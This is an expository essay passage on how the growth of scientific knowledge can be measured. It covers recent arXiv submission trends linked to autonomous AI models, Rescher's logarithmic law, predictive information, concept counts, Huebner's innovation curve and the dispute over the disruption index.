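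The effect on total submissions took longer to appear. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, found that arXiv submissions had grown by about 9% a year for three decades, and that the release of ChatGPT in 2022 had no visible effect on submissions outside computer science. Some people alarmed about arXiv have mistaken this ordinary exponential growth for acceleration. *MIRAI* (2026) contrasts the eight years arXiv took to grow from one million papers to two million with the four it took to reach three million, but at the earlier growth rate the third million would have taken only 4.7 years.

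A real break in the trend of arXiv submissions came between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after AI companies released models that can work through long tasks on their own. Outside computer science, mathematicians submitted 3,945 papers in September 2025 and 8,203 in September 2026. Two-thirds of that growth came from a larger number of authors, so a few people submitting many papers cannot explain it. From 1 October arXiv allowed each submitter only two new papers a month, but October still set a record of 42,152 submissions across all fields (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

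The extra papers may contain real research. Contaldi found the largest increases in fields where research consists of reasoning and writing. In theoretical particle physics, growth in submissions rose from 4% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, while in experimental particle physics it fell from 14% to 11%. He argues that this pattern is to be expected if the new models can carry a research problem through to the end as well as write it up. For his own paper, an AI model working under his direction collected the data, analysed them and wrote the first draft in under four hours. He estimates that this would have taken him at least a working week.

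Nee and colleagues separate "information flow", which we can count as papers arrive, from "knowledge value", which includes whether a result is correct, new and useful to others, and takes years to judge. Mathematicians produced twice as many papers in September 2026 as in September 2025. We can't infer from this whether they also proved new theorems twice as fast, because a proof of an old conjecture and a restatement of a known lemma each count as one paper.

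## Knowledge measured in distinctions and predictions

A distinction is a yes-or-no question about the world that existing knowledge can answer. For example, someone who knows mushrooms can answer "Is this mushroom poisonous?" Goetz thought that knowledge measured this way was probably not growing exponentially, even though the number of bits was. If he was right, the two-million-fold growth of the scientific literature since 1665 is a poor measure of how much more people can now distinguish or predict.

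### Questions and cases

Suppose a doctor has three tests, each with a positive or a negative result, and cannot work out any result from the other two. Together, the tests separate eight kinds of patient, because each test splits every existing group in two. A fourth such test would make sixteen kinds. In general, n independent yes-or-no questions separate 2ⁿ kinds of case.

Telling N cases apart takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no questions. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, 33 well-chosen questions could identify any person alive. If the population doubled, one more question would be enough.

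The number of questions and the number of cases therefore grow differently. If doctors invent one independent test per decade, the number of questions they can answer grows linearly, while the number of kinds of patient they can tell apart doubles every decade. Medicine would have reached synergy if measured in cases, with a doubling time of ten years, but the same history shows no feedback if measured in questions.

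*Superintelligence 5* treats the two measures as one when Goetz writes of the "number of distinctions or predictions". In an earlier calculation, he used "distinction" to mean a question. But a doctor who knows how the illness develops in each kind of patient can make eight predictions with three yes-or-no tests and sixteen with four, so the number of predictions, like the number of cases, can double with each added test. Goetz's doubt about exponential growth is therefore plausible for distinctions but much less so for predictions.

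### Goetz's logarithm

Goetz made that calculation in 2009 and concluded that the number of distinctions grows as the logarithm of the data. He assumed that the data are random, with independent and equally likely items. Log₂ N questions are enough to identify one of N such items, so a thousand items take 10 questions and a million take 20.

Sample sizes give a more practical reason to expect the same law. Suppose doctors use yes-or-no tests to sort patients into kinds, and need to observe ten patients of each kind to learn how it responds to a drug. Each additional test doubles the number of patients they need, from 20 with one test to 10,240 with ten and about 10.5 million with twenty. With 33 tests, they would need about ten times as many people as there are on Earth.

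Scientists can often do much better, because the assumptions rarely hold. If each test result changes the chance of recovery by a fixed amount, regardless of the other results, doctors only have to estimate a baseline and one number per test. Twenty tests then require 21 estimates instead of a million. Some kinds of patient are also rarer than others, and doctors can do without data on combinations of results that hardly ever occur.

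Scientists also don't have to collect data at random. If an engineer looking for a break in a cable with a million segments checks them in random order, she needs half a million tests on average. If she instead tests whether a signal reaches the midpoint, and keeps repeating this on the half with the break, she needs only 20. Each of these tests gives her a full distinction, so her distinctions grow in proportion to her data.

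Goetz himself also objected that the logarithm may count only the non-redundant part of knowledge. A botanist who can recognise an oak by its leaves can't distinguish any more species after learning what its bark looks like, but she can now recognise an oak in winter, so it would be odd to say that she has learned nothing. If redundant knowledge counts in full, knowledge grows as fast as information. Goetz therefore left the measure of knowledge somewhere between the logarithm of information and information itself.

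This is a very wide range. The table applies it to the scientific literature, using the average growth rate since 1665.

| If knowledge grows as | Change since 1665 | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|
| The amount of text | 2 million times | Doubles every 17.3 years |
| The square root of the text | 1,400 times | Doubles every 35 years |
| The tenth root of the text | 4.3 times | Doubles every 173 years |
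| The logarithm of the text | 21 equal steps | Linear |

If text grows exponentially, any fixed power of it between zero and one also grows exponentially, but more slowly. Knowledge that grew as the tenth root of the text would still grow in proportion to itself, though far too slowly to be called a take-off. If knowledge grew as the logarithm of the text, its growth would be linear. Whether knowledge measured this way shows synergy therefore depends on whether it grows as a logarithm or as a small power of information, and the two can look much alike over a short period.

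### Rescher's logarithmic law

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher defended the logarithm on other grounds. In *Epistemetrics*, Rescher (2006) rejects a simple count of facts, because a person who knows one general truth can infer countless particular ones. He instead distinguishes information from knowledge. As a first approximation, he measures information by the amount of text needed to state it. Knowledge is information that people have checked and organised into a coherent system, an idea he takes from Immanuel Kant. Rescher's law is that knowledge grows as the logarithm of information.

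Rescher names his principles after earlier thinkers, sometimes because their work merely suggested the idea. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews traces the logarithmic relation back at least to Edward Gibbon, the historian of Rome. Rescher took the idea that knowledge becomes more finely divided as it develops from the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer. The American historian Henry Adams was among the first to express mathematically how exponential growth in the scientific enterprise could accompany only steady growth in knowledge.

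A well-organised textbook shows why a logarithm might appear. Its chapters contain sections, which contain paragraphs. If every heading has ten smaller headings under it, a text ten times as long needs only one more level. The depth of the outline therefore grows as the logarithm of the length. Rescher uses this kind of depth to measure how far knowledge has developed.

The law implies diminishing returns. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* explains that the knowledge gained from new information is inversely proportional to the information already at hand. A new book adds ten times as much to a library of 100 books as to a library of 1,000. So if information grows exponentially, knowledge grows only linearly.

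Since 1665 the literature has doubled about 21 times, so under Rescher's law knowledge has advanced by about 21 equal steps, one every 17.3 years. The latest step took about as much new text as everything published before it. How many times larger knowledge has become depends on how much people knew in 1665, which the law does not specify. Knowledge has doubled if they started with 21 steps' worth, and grown 22-fold if they started with one.

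The review describes knowledge as growing with the logarithm of information, but adds that doubling knowledge means quadrupling information. This error exposes a gap in the argument. Under a logarithmic law, doubling knowledge requires squaring the information. Quadrupling would be right if knowledge grew as the square root of information.

The slip may come from an argument about combinations that the review also describes. If concepts stand for knowledge and pairs of concepts for information, knowledge grows as the square root of information, so it still grows exponentially when information does. It grows as the logarithm only if we count combinations of every size, because each new concept then doubles their number. Scientists connect ideas in pairs, but hardly any of the roughly one million possible combinations of 20 concepts would mean anything to them.

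Rescher also reaches the logarithm by starting from the physicist Pierre Duhem's observation that scientists can make a claim more precise only by making it less certain. For example, we can be more certain that a tree is between 15 and 35 feet tall than that it is between 20 and 30. Rescher turns this into a formula in which a claim's security multiplied by its detail cannot exceed a constant, and points out that the area under such a curve grows as a logarithm. But Duhem's observation only requires the curve to slope downwards, so the logarithm depends on Rescher's choice of curve. If detail were inversely proportional to the square root of security, the area would grow as a square root instead.

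The remaining evidence is historical. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt notes that in 1978 Rescher inferred the law from a steady rate of first-rate discoveries at a time when resources were growing exponentially. A steady rate of discovery therefore can't also independently confirm the law.

The reviewer is uneasy about the definition of knowledge too, which seems to shift between "high quality information", adequate understanding and fully systematic knowledge. He also doubts that progress always makes a subject more complex, since a new concept can remove old complications. Electromagnetic theory brought electricity, magnetism and light under one set of equations. An outline of physics might have lost a few headings as a result, even though physicists understood far more.

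### Predictive information

The best support for a logarithmic law comes from mathematics. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the number of bits that past observations provide about future ones. Past tosses of a coin known to be fair provide none, but if the coin's bias is unknown, they help an observer estimate it and so predict later tosses.

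The error in that estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, so each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many tosses and adds about 3.3 bits. By this reckoning, a million tosses provide about 10 bits of predictive information, although the record of the tosses may contain nearly a million bits.

The general result is that, for a model with d adjustable numbers, or parameters, and N observations, predictive information grows approximately as

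(d/2) log₂ N

The coin has one parameter, its bias. A model with 100 parameters gains 50 bits of predictive information each time the data double, whether from 1,000 observations to 2,000 or from a million to two million. Predictive information therefore grows linearly when data grow exponentially. This is close to Rescher's law, but Bialek and his colleagues derive it from explicit assumptions about learning, and it doesn't depend on how people organise textbooks.

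It does require the number of parameters to stay fixed, and a simulation in the same paper shows why this matters. Bialek and colleagues generated three rows of a billion "spins", which behave like tiny magnets that point up or down. In the first row, each spin influenced its neighbour with a strength that never changed. In the second, the strength changed at random every 400,000 spins, so an observer had one number to learn from each stretch. In the third, distant spins also influenced each other weakly, and longer stretches revealed more of these influences.

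The total information in a string of spins grew in proportion to its length in all three rows, so counting bits did not reveal any difference in kind between them. The predictive part of that information stayed constant where the strength was fixed, grew logarithmically with length where there was one number to learn, and grew as a power of the length where there were always more influences to find.

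*Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, a shorter paper by the same three researchers, explains that such power laws arise when more data allow a more detailed description, which in effect adds parameters. For example, predictive information can grow as the square root of the number of observations when the task is to learn a smooth probability curve without knowing its formula. The researchers suggest that language works this way too, since a reader draws on spelling, then grammar, then the subject of the whole book.

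Much of science probably works this way too. Physicists who repeat one measurement with the same instrument are like the coin-tosser, and need a hundred times as much data for each new decimal place. But biologists who study a new species have new things to predict, and the list of parameters grows with the data. If predictive information then grows as a power of the data, exponential growth in data produces exponential growth in predictive information, though at a lower rate. The mathematics supports logarithmic growth only for work within a fixed model, not for science as a whole.

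In either case, Bialek and colleagues show that predictive information always grows more slowly than total information, so the share of the data that is useful for prediction shrinks towards zero. This result assumes that the statistical properties of the process behind the data stay the same and that observers only watch it. Experimenters who choose what to measure can raise the share considerably, as the engineer with the broken cable does.

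### Counting concepts in titles

One way to measure scientific knowledge is to count the concepts scientists write about, since nobody can list all the questions they can answer. Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, counted concepts in the titles of about 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, over periods of 67 to 125 years. Her software split each title into phrases of up to three words and discarded general words such as "study" and "method". "Mass-energy equivalence" would count as one concept, separate from "mass" and "energy".

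A longer text nearly always contains more different phrases, so Milojević counted the different phrases in equal quotas of 10,000 title phrases, each from roughly 3,000 articles. The method could detect when 1 or 2% of the titles in an astronomy quota came from another field. It also showed that the Web of Science database had mistakenly filed 46 medical articles from *The Lancet* under the *Astrophysical Journal*.

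The number of articles published each year grew a hundredfold to a thousandfold, but the number of different phrases per quota grew only a few-fold. The two didn't always move together. During the Second World War, the output of the physics journals fell to a fifth of its earlier level, but the variety of phrases didn't fall. In the 1970s, their output stayed flat while variety grew faster than at any other time.

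Milojević also found that papers by the largest teams were the least varied. In physics and astronomy, a quota of papers by single authors was as varied as a quota from the whole field. Papers by teams of ten covered 85% of that range, and physics papers with more than 100 authors covered only 35%. Mixing papers from large teams into a quota by single authors reduced its variety, so the large teams were not exploring a separate set of topics.

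Milojević concludes that the cognitive territory of science expands "on linear scales" while publication grows exponentially. The evidence for linear expansion is weaker than it looks, because a quota of 10,000 phrases cannot contain more than 10,000 different ones. Her conversion formula for physics implies that some quotas already contained over 4,900 different phrases, so the count could only about double from there, whatever physicists discovered. To rise a hundredfold, as the number of articles did, the count would have had to start below 100. She chose the quota size to keep the measure accurate within its range, but a quota of any size limits how far the count can rise.

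A quota also measures variety at one time, not an accumulated stock. If a field dropped all its topics every ten years and took up equally varied new ones, each quota would contain the same number of different phrases. The method would show no growth, even though the field had studied ten times as many topics after a century as after its first decade. Milojević's physics data for the early twentieth century also show little change, although physicists were creating relativity and quantum mechanics at the time. She explains that her physics articles come only from American journals, while most founders of these theories worked and published in Europe. A revolutionary idea also adds no more to a count of phrases than a minor one.

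A running total of different words grows differently, as a power of the text's length, according to an empirical rule called Heaps' law. The exponent is usually about 0.4 to 0.6 for English. With an exponent of 0.5, a text four times as long has twice the vocabulary. At that exponent, the total vocabulary of the scientific literature would have grown about 1,400-fold since 1665, doubling every 35 years, as in the square-root row of the earlier table.

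Heaps' law and Milojević's finding are compatible. If a writer draws on the same language for a whole career, every 10,000-word sample of their work will be about equally varied, even as the total number of different words they have used keeps growing. A small rise in variety per quota is therefore consistent with either linear or exponential growth in the total number of concepts.

Vocabulary can grow without knowledge growing, because it includes names, misprints and new labels for old ideas. Typing letters and spaces at random would also produce an ever-growing number of different "words", roughly in line with Heaps' law. The law makes slower exponential growth in concepts plausible, but it can't show that people can answer exponentially more questions.

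The same contrast between output and range appears in research on scientists' use of AI. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026, *Nature*) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But the papers that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower.

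This too measures spread, so the total range of topics can grow while each sample becomes slightly narrower. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of AI from the choices of its adopters, who may prefer subjects with plenty of data. Much of the evidence concerns machine learning used as a tool for analysis, so it is weak evidence about systems that choose and solve problems themselves. Still, the number of papers differs threefold while the spread of topics differs slightly in the opposite direction, which is a good reason not to substitute either number for the other.

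### Unlimited predictions and null results

Two kinds of discovery make it hard to measure knowledge by counting distinctions or predictions. One is a theory that makes unlimited predictions, such as Newton's law of gravitation, which predicts where the planets will be on any date. If each date counts as a separate prediction, the total is already infinite, and no later discovery in physics could increase it.

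Counting only independent distinctions leads to the opposite absurdity. The planets' positions on different dates aren't independent. A program of perhaps 10,000 bits could regenerate the earlier table of a century's positions, so the table contains at most about 10,000 independent distinctions. A record of a million coin tosses contains a million, so by this measure the person who wrote down the tosses would know a hundred times as much as the astronomer.

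Daniele Fanelli, who studies the methods of science, proposed a measure that avoids both results. Fanelli (2019), in *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge*, treats knowledge as compression, and divides the information that a theory explains by all the information involved:

K = information explained / (information in the phenomenon + input data + length of the theory)

Suppose the law and the starting data together take 10,000 bits, and one day's planetary positions take 320 bits. For a single later date, K is 320 divided by 10,320, or about 0.03, because the law and starting data are far longer than the positions they predict. For a full century of daily positions, which take 11.7 million bits, K is about 0.999. K gets closer to 1 as more dates are added but never reaches it, so it stays finite even with unlimited predictions.

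The astronomer's K rises as new data arrive, whereas K for a list of coin tosses falls, as one would want. A "theory" that lists a million tosses explains a million bits and is a million bits long, so its K is one half. After another million tosses, which the list does not explain, K falls to a third.

However, Fanelli's K cannot replace k in Goetz's equation. K measures how efficiently a theory explains something, and it is a ratio that cannot exceed 1, so it cannot keep growing exponentially or even linearly. Two theories in unrelated fields that each score 0.9 explain more together than either does alone, but their combined score need not be higher. Under Fanelli's test of progress, which is more useful here, a field advances if the range of things it explains, or the accuracy with which it explains them, grows by more than the theory and data it needs. Nobody has applied this test to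 all of science from 1665 to the present.

The other troublesome case is a null result, in which an experiment finds no effect. It can add as much knowledge as a positive result if knowledge is counted in distinctions. If doctors think a drug has an even chance of working, a conclusive trial gives them one bit of information whether or not the drug works. If it doesn't, they can stop prescribing it.

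Fanelli's framework gives different answers depending on what one is trying to explain. In *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions for biomedical experiments*, Fanelli, Tan and colleagues (2025) calculated K for experiments that compared a treated group with a control group. Here K measures how well treatment predicts whether an individual result falls above or below the overall median. A treatment with no effect predicts nothing, so its K is zero.

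The 69 researchers surveyed tended to expect experiments with a higher K to replicate. This is evidence that K captures something about how experts judge a finding. The team did not yet have the replication results, so they could not test whether the experts' predictions, or those based on K, were accurate.

In the 2019 paper, by contrast, Fanelli asks how much a negative result narrows a set of competing hypotheses. Ruling out one of T hypotheses yields an amount of knowledge at most proportional to log₂(T/(T−1)). This logarithm is one bit for two equally likely hypotheses, where eliminating one settles the matter, but only about 0.0014 bits for 1,024.

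The value of a null result therefore depends on what people believed beforehand. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that most physicists thought carried light, and found far less than they had expected. Few physicists had doubted the ether, so a result that called it into question was worth far more than a null result from a trial of an unpromising drug, which would score close to zero.

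## Knowledge measured in important advances

An important advance is a discovery or invention that passes a stated test of significance, such as inclusion in a history of science. Counting the entries for each decade in such a history is much easier than counting the questions people can answer. Goetz used this measure when he claimed that scientists had become thousands of times less productive.

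The compiler of a list of advances can change the shape of the curve by choosing which advances to include and how to date them. An editor who includes only the 100 greatest discoveries may find a different rate of growth from one who includes 8,000. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, but biologists took little notice until 1900, so the laws of heredity could count as an advance of either year. Calculating a rate also requires choosing what to divide by, such as the number of scientists, the money they spend or the population of the world.

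A graph in *Inventive processes in nature* shows how much such choices can matter. It plots innovations per billion people per year. The first seven points come from a timeline of historic inventions, and the last two come from patent applications, on the assumption that 2% of them see any real use. If the true share were 1%, the last two points would be half as high.

### Goetz's two estimates

Goetz reported that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He assumed that the number of scientists grew by about as much, so the number of advances per year hardly changed. With a constant number per year, the stock of important advances grows linearly. But he also estimated that important knowledge doubled every 50 to 100 years between 1600 and 1940, which is exponential growth at a rate *a* of 0.007 to 0.014 per year.

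These estimates conflict less than they seem to. With a doubling time of 50 to 100 years, the yearly flow would have risen only 2.6-fold to 7-fold between 1800 and 1940. Goetz's figure for the fall per scientist is uncertain by a factor of ten, so a rise of that size could easily go unnoticed.

Goetz was later unsure about the number of scientists because papers per scientist and authors per paper had both risen, and the two increases might not have cancelled out. Fanelli and Larivière found that output per scientist, adjusted for co-authorship, did not rise, which suggests that the increases roughly cancelled out in the twentieth century. If so, the number of scientists grew at least as fast as the number of papers, which rose several thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, so Goetz's guess was probably about right.

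His numerator is more doubtful. Suppose a historian gives every generation a chapter of similar length, with about 50 discoveries. Advances per scientist will then fall as fast as the number of scientists rises, whatever the scientists discover. Goetz's result has this pattern. He thought the public had a similar habit of picking each generation's most impressive achievement and calling whoever did it an Einstein, without knowing how hard it was.

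Another participant in the discussion objected that people judge significance by context, and so pick out only the top-level discoveries. Modern science might have as many of these as earlier science did, but with many more layers of discovery underneath. The sequence of the human genome, for example, might be one entry in a history of science, but it depended on enzymes that copy DNA, machines that read it and software that assembled the fragments. On this view, the number of top-level discoveries has stayed roughly constant, but an entry from 2000 represents more knowledge than one from 1800.

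### Huebner's peak in 1873

Goetz never published his counts, but the physicist Jonathan Huebner published a similar count in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He started with a list of 8,583 events from a history of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He kept the 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages, which he put in the 1450s, and defined the rate of innovation as events per year divided by world population.

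The rate rose unevenly until the nineteenth century, reached its highest point in the decade around 1845, and fell through the twentieth century. Huebner fitted this curve to the yearly data:

r = 15.11 P^0.3078 exp(−0.00001732 [P^0.3078 (t − 1832)]²)

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is the population in billions and t is the year. If the population were constant, this would be an ordinary bell curve with its peak in 1832. Population growth makes the bell taller and narrower, and moves the peak to 1873. According to the curve, in 2024 the rate would drop below three events per year per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages.

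Huebner then multiplied the rate by the population and added up the result over all time, past and future, to get what he called the economic limit of technology. By this estimate, people had reached 85% of the limit by 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

The limit follows from the choice of curve, because the area under a bell curve is finite and fitting one to any history of invention implies that invention will run out. Huebner compared the bell curve only with a model in which the rate per head rises exponentially because people with more technology to build on become ever more productive. This is synergy for each person, or dk/dt = akP in the notation used earlier. His data count against that model but do not establish a limit. If the world produced 40 important advances a year forever while its population grew, the rate per head would fall every year, but the stock would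 still grow without end. Although 2018 has passed, nobody can check the forecast, because nobody can count the advances that people have yet to make.

Huebner notes that the absolute number of events rose in the twentieth century, but population grew faster. Multiplying his fitted rate by population gives about 26 events in 1900, 41 in 1980 and 36 in 2000. Even at three events per billion people, a world of eight billion would still have 24 a year, roughly the number at the end of the nineteenth century and far more than in any medieval year. In *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, Cowen and Southwood (2019) find the same split across a wide range of measures. Per-head measures suggest a slowdown, while most of the totals are doing well.

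A less noticed result in Huebner's paper matters more for the question of synergy than the peak does. He fitted an exponential to the stock of advances between 1453 and 1873 and found growth of 0.7% a year, or a doubling time of 100 years, which is at the slow end of Goetz's range. Extended to 2004, the exponential reaches 90% of the supposed limit, compared with 85% on the bell curve. The two curves differ by about 6% after 131 years, so Huebner's list of advances is nearly as compatible with slow exponential growth as with a coming end to innovation. The gap would be easier to see by 2038, when the exponential reaches 114% and the bell curve 95%.

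The doubling time depends on whether the starting stock includes earlier events. Huebner left out 1,385 of them. If they are included, the stock grew only 6.2-fold in the next 550 years, doubling about every 210 years on average.

### The replies to Huebner

Huebner's conclusion drew objections even before the journal printed it. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), an article in *New Scientist*, reported several of them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called the list arbitrary and said it had no basis as a measure of innovation. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, would rather track capabilities such as the speed of transport and the cost of computing, only some of which have grown exponentially.

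Kurzweil's charge is partly wrong, because the shape of the curve is not a quirk of one pair of editors. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* cites a 2012 comparison by Woodley, which found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's numbers and those in *Human Accomplishment*, for which Charles Murray counted eminent people and works. The shape could still come from habits that most historians share, such as giving each period a similar amount of space.

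John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change, told Adler that innovation was becoming harder for people to see. He gave the example of a modern car, whose design and manufacture involve an enormous amount of computation that nobody records as an invention. Huebner answered that anything the chroniclers of technology fail to notice is probably minor. His answer assumes that chroniclers apply the same standard to hidden improvements as to visible ones, which Smart disputes.

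The standard may also have shifted in the other direction, becoming looser for recent events. Huebner points out that space shuttle flights from 1981 to 2003 account for 37 entries in the list. The first flight demonstrated a new technology, but many of the later ones were routine by comparison. He argues that the true decline is therefore steeper than his graph shows. However, editors writing in 2004 could not know which discoveries of the 1990s would turn out to matter. They may have left out work whose importance, like that of Mendel's, would be recognized only later, which would make the recent decline look steeper than it was. Neither bias can explain much of the fall between 1873 and 1950, because the editors had at least half a century of hindsight about that period.

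World population is also a strange measure of scientific effort, because much of its growth took place in poor countries where few people had the chance to do research. The physicist Theodore Modis, in *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005), describes the result as a decline in the share of the world's population who produce innovations. Huebner recognised the problem and tried American patents per American instead, which peaked in 1916. This rate had halved by 1985, but Reason (2005) reports that by 1999 it was back to three-quarters of the peak. Patent laws changed a good deal over the same period, so a patent of 1999 may not represent the same amount of invention as one of 1916.

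Other denominators make the decline look worse. World output per head grew almost tenfold in the twentieth century while population grew less than fourfold, so Huebner calculates that dividing by output per head instead of population would make the decline 2.55 times larger. Dividing by the number of scientists would make it larger still. Even when the number of advances rises, the rate can fall by almost any amount, depending on the denominator.

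### Quality levels

Price and Rescher compared two totals, so they did not need a denominator. Both expected important work to grow more slowly than scientific work as a whole. Price thought the number of scientists grows roughly as the square of the number of good ones, so a country that wants twice as many good scientists has to support four times as many in all. Rescher called a similar relation Rousseau's law. Furner (2002), in *Rousseau's law*, quotes two versions of it: a population of n has about √n highly visible members, and the volume of really important production is the square root of total production.

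By this rule, a field with 10,000 papers has 100 important ones. At a million papers, it has 1,000 important ones, so their share falls from 1% to 0.1%. Rescher extended the idea to several levels of quality. The number of papers at each level grows as a power of the total, with smaller powers at higher levels, and the number at the top level grows as the logarithm of the total. The table applies his levels to the growth of the literature since 1665.

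| Quality level | Grows as | Change since 1665 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | The total | 2 million times | 17.3 years |
| At least significant | Three-quarter power | 53,000 times | 23 years |
| At least important | Square root | 1,400 times | 35 years |
| At least very important | Fourth root | 37.6 times | 69 years |
| First-rate | Logarithm | 21 equal steps | Keeps lengthening |

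Goetz's doubling time of 50 to 100 years fits the fourth root best. If the literature grows exponentially, so does every level except the top one. The number of important advances can therefore grow exponentially without any feedback of its own, at a fraction of the literature's rate.

If the quality of papers had the same distribution in every century and historians applied a fixed standard, important papers would be a constant share of all papers. A power below 1 means that this share has fallen, so either the average quality of papers has declined or historians have raised their standard.

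A rising standard for what counts as important could by itself make the number of important advances grow logarithmically, even if the scientists of every century were equally good. Suppose a paper's quality is a matter of luck, with the same odds in every century, and a historian lists a paper only if it is better than every earlier one. The second paper has one chance in two of getting onto the list, the hundredth one in a hundred, and the nth one in n. The expected length of the list is the sum of these chances, about ln n + 0.58 for large n. Two million papers would produce about 15 entries.

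*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tests Rescher's levels against nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. It compares the number of people who worked in each discipline with the number who made first-rate contributions. A square-root law fitted the early phases better, while Rescher's logarithm fitted the later ones. If a discipline grows from 100 researchers to 10,000, the number of first-rate contributors rises tenfold under the square-root law but only doubles under the logarithm.

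Wagner-Döbler found slower growth at higher levels of quality, as Rescher had expected. Mathematics and physics did not differ in this respect, even though mathematicians don't need ever more expensive instruments. But the relation between the number of researchers and the number of first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly, which he takes as a sign that progress comes in cycles. He also found constant or increasing returns when he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms. Mathematicians were producing more and more theorems while the number of first-rate mathematicians lagged behind, and he suggests that Rescher's principle describes a kind of mass production.

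This is better evidence for a logarithmic law than Rescher's own, because it comes from comparing two series in particular disciplines. But it covers only one century, and later judges still decided who was first-rate. A change from a square root to a logarithm could mean that discovery became harder as the disciplines matured, or that the judges had more famous predecessors to compare people with.

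### Nobel discoveries and breakthrough patents

For their 2018 *Atlantic* article *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen showed scientists pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries and asked which of the two was more important. Physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s through the 1930s above most later ones. In chemistry and medicine, later discoveries did slightly better than earlier ones.

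The rules fix the number of Nobel Prizes, so the stock of prizewinning discoveries has to grow roughly linearly. The survey found that each discovery is about as important as before. This is a poor result because the prize committees choose from far more research than they did a century ago, and the best of a million papers should be better than the best of ten thousand if the spread of quality is the same. Hindsight may explain some of the shortfall, since physicists learn relativity and quantum mechanics as students and have had decades to see what came of them. Collison and Nielsen also had very few prizes to work with for physics done after 1990, because the committee had mostly rewarded older work.

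With patents, researchers can apply one rule to every period. Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou and their co-authors scored American patents by their wording. A patent gets a high score if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that the invention was new and that others took it up. According to Freethink's *How should we measure innovation?*, the results cover about 200 years of American invention. The highest-scoring patents came in waves in the late nineteenth century, in the 1920s and 1930s, and from the 1980s onwards.

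The last wave does not fit Huebner's single bell curve, in which invention per head should have kept falling. The method also avoids much of the hindsight problem, because every patent gets the same number of years to influence others. But the method has weaknesses. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues explain in the online appendix to *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* that they took patents since 1976 from the patent office's website, where the text is in a standard format, but had to get older ones from Google's patent search. They adjusted the scores for the year of each patent to allow for changes in language and text quality, but this would also have removed any steady rise in the importance of the average patent.

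### The disruption index

Citations provide another automatic measure. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century. They analysed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with the CD index, which is based on the idea that when a paper changes its field, later researchers cite it and stop citing the work it built on.

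Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, give the formula:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. The 2023 study counted later papers published within five years of the paper. If six later papers cite only the paper, four cite both and ten cite only its references, the index is (6 − 4)/20, or 0.1. The index can range from −1 to 1.

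If a paper has no references, no later paper can cite them, so B and R are zero and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. Holst and colleagues found 972,161 such perfect scores among the papers in the 2023 study and 142,362 among the patents. A fault in the plotting software had left them out of the graphs of how scores were distributed, although the averages included them. In a second database, 97% of the papers with perfect scores had no recorded references. The team then looked up 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references, which the database had failed to record.

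Such errors became rarer over time, and this alone can lower the average score. If 5% of papers score 1 by mistake and all the others score 0, the average is 0.05. If better record-keeping cuts the mistakes to 2%, the average drops to 0.02, although no paper has become less disruptive. When Holst and colleagues removed the perfect scores, the decline for papers almost disappeared, and the decline for patents shrank.

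Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline remains when papers without references are excluded. In the critics' preferred database, the average paper's disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, slightly more than the change in the share of women in research teams over the same period. In their own data, with the critics' correction for missing references, the disruptiveness index fell by 0.082. They compare this with the gap between an average paper (0.040) and one by a Nobel laureate (0.131).

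They also criticised the second database, in which missing references are about three times as common as in theirs. Of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, 48 were also in the database used for the 2023 study, which had properly recorded the references of 45. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, adds that one in five works in the critics' sample is not research. The sample includes editorials, obituaries and children's books.

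*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026, and each side claimed to be right. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where most of the critics work, said that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected, but that this does not mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. The title of the critique's 2024 version called dataset artefacts "the hidden drivers" of the decline, but the *Nature* version has a more modest title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*.

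The two positions are closer than the press releases suggest. The 2023 paper reported a fall from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences and a larger one in the social sciences. The later figure, a fall of 0.082, is perhaps a quarter of the one for the physical sciences, although the comparison is rough because the later figure also allows for changes in how people cite. Its statistical significance adds little, since even a trivial difference is significant with millions of papers. It seems that most of the original decline came from bad data and that a smaller decline remains.

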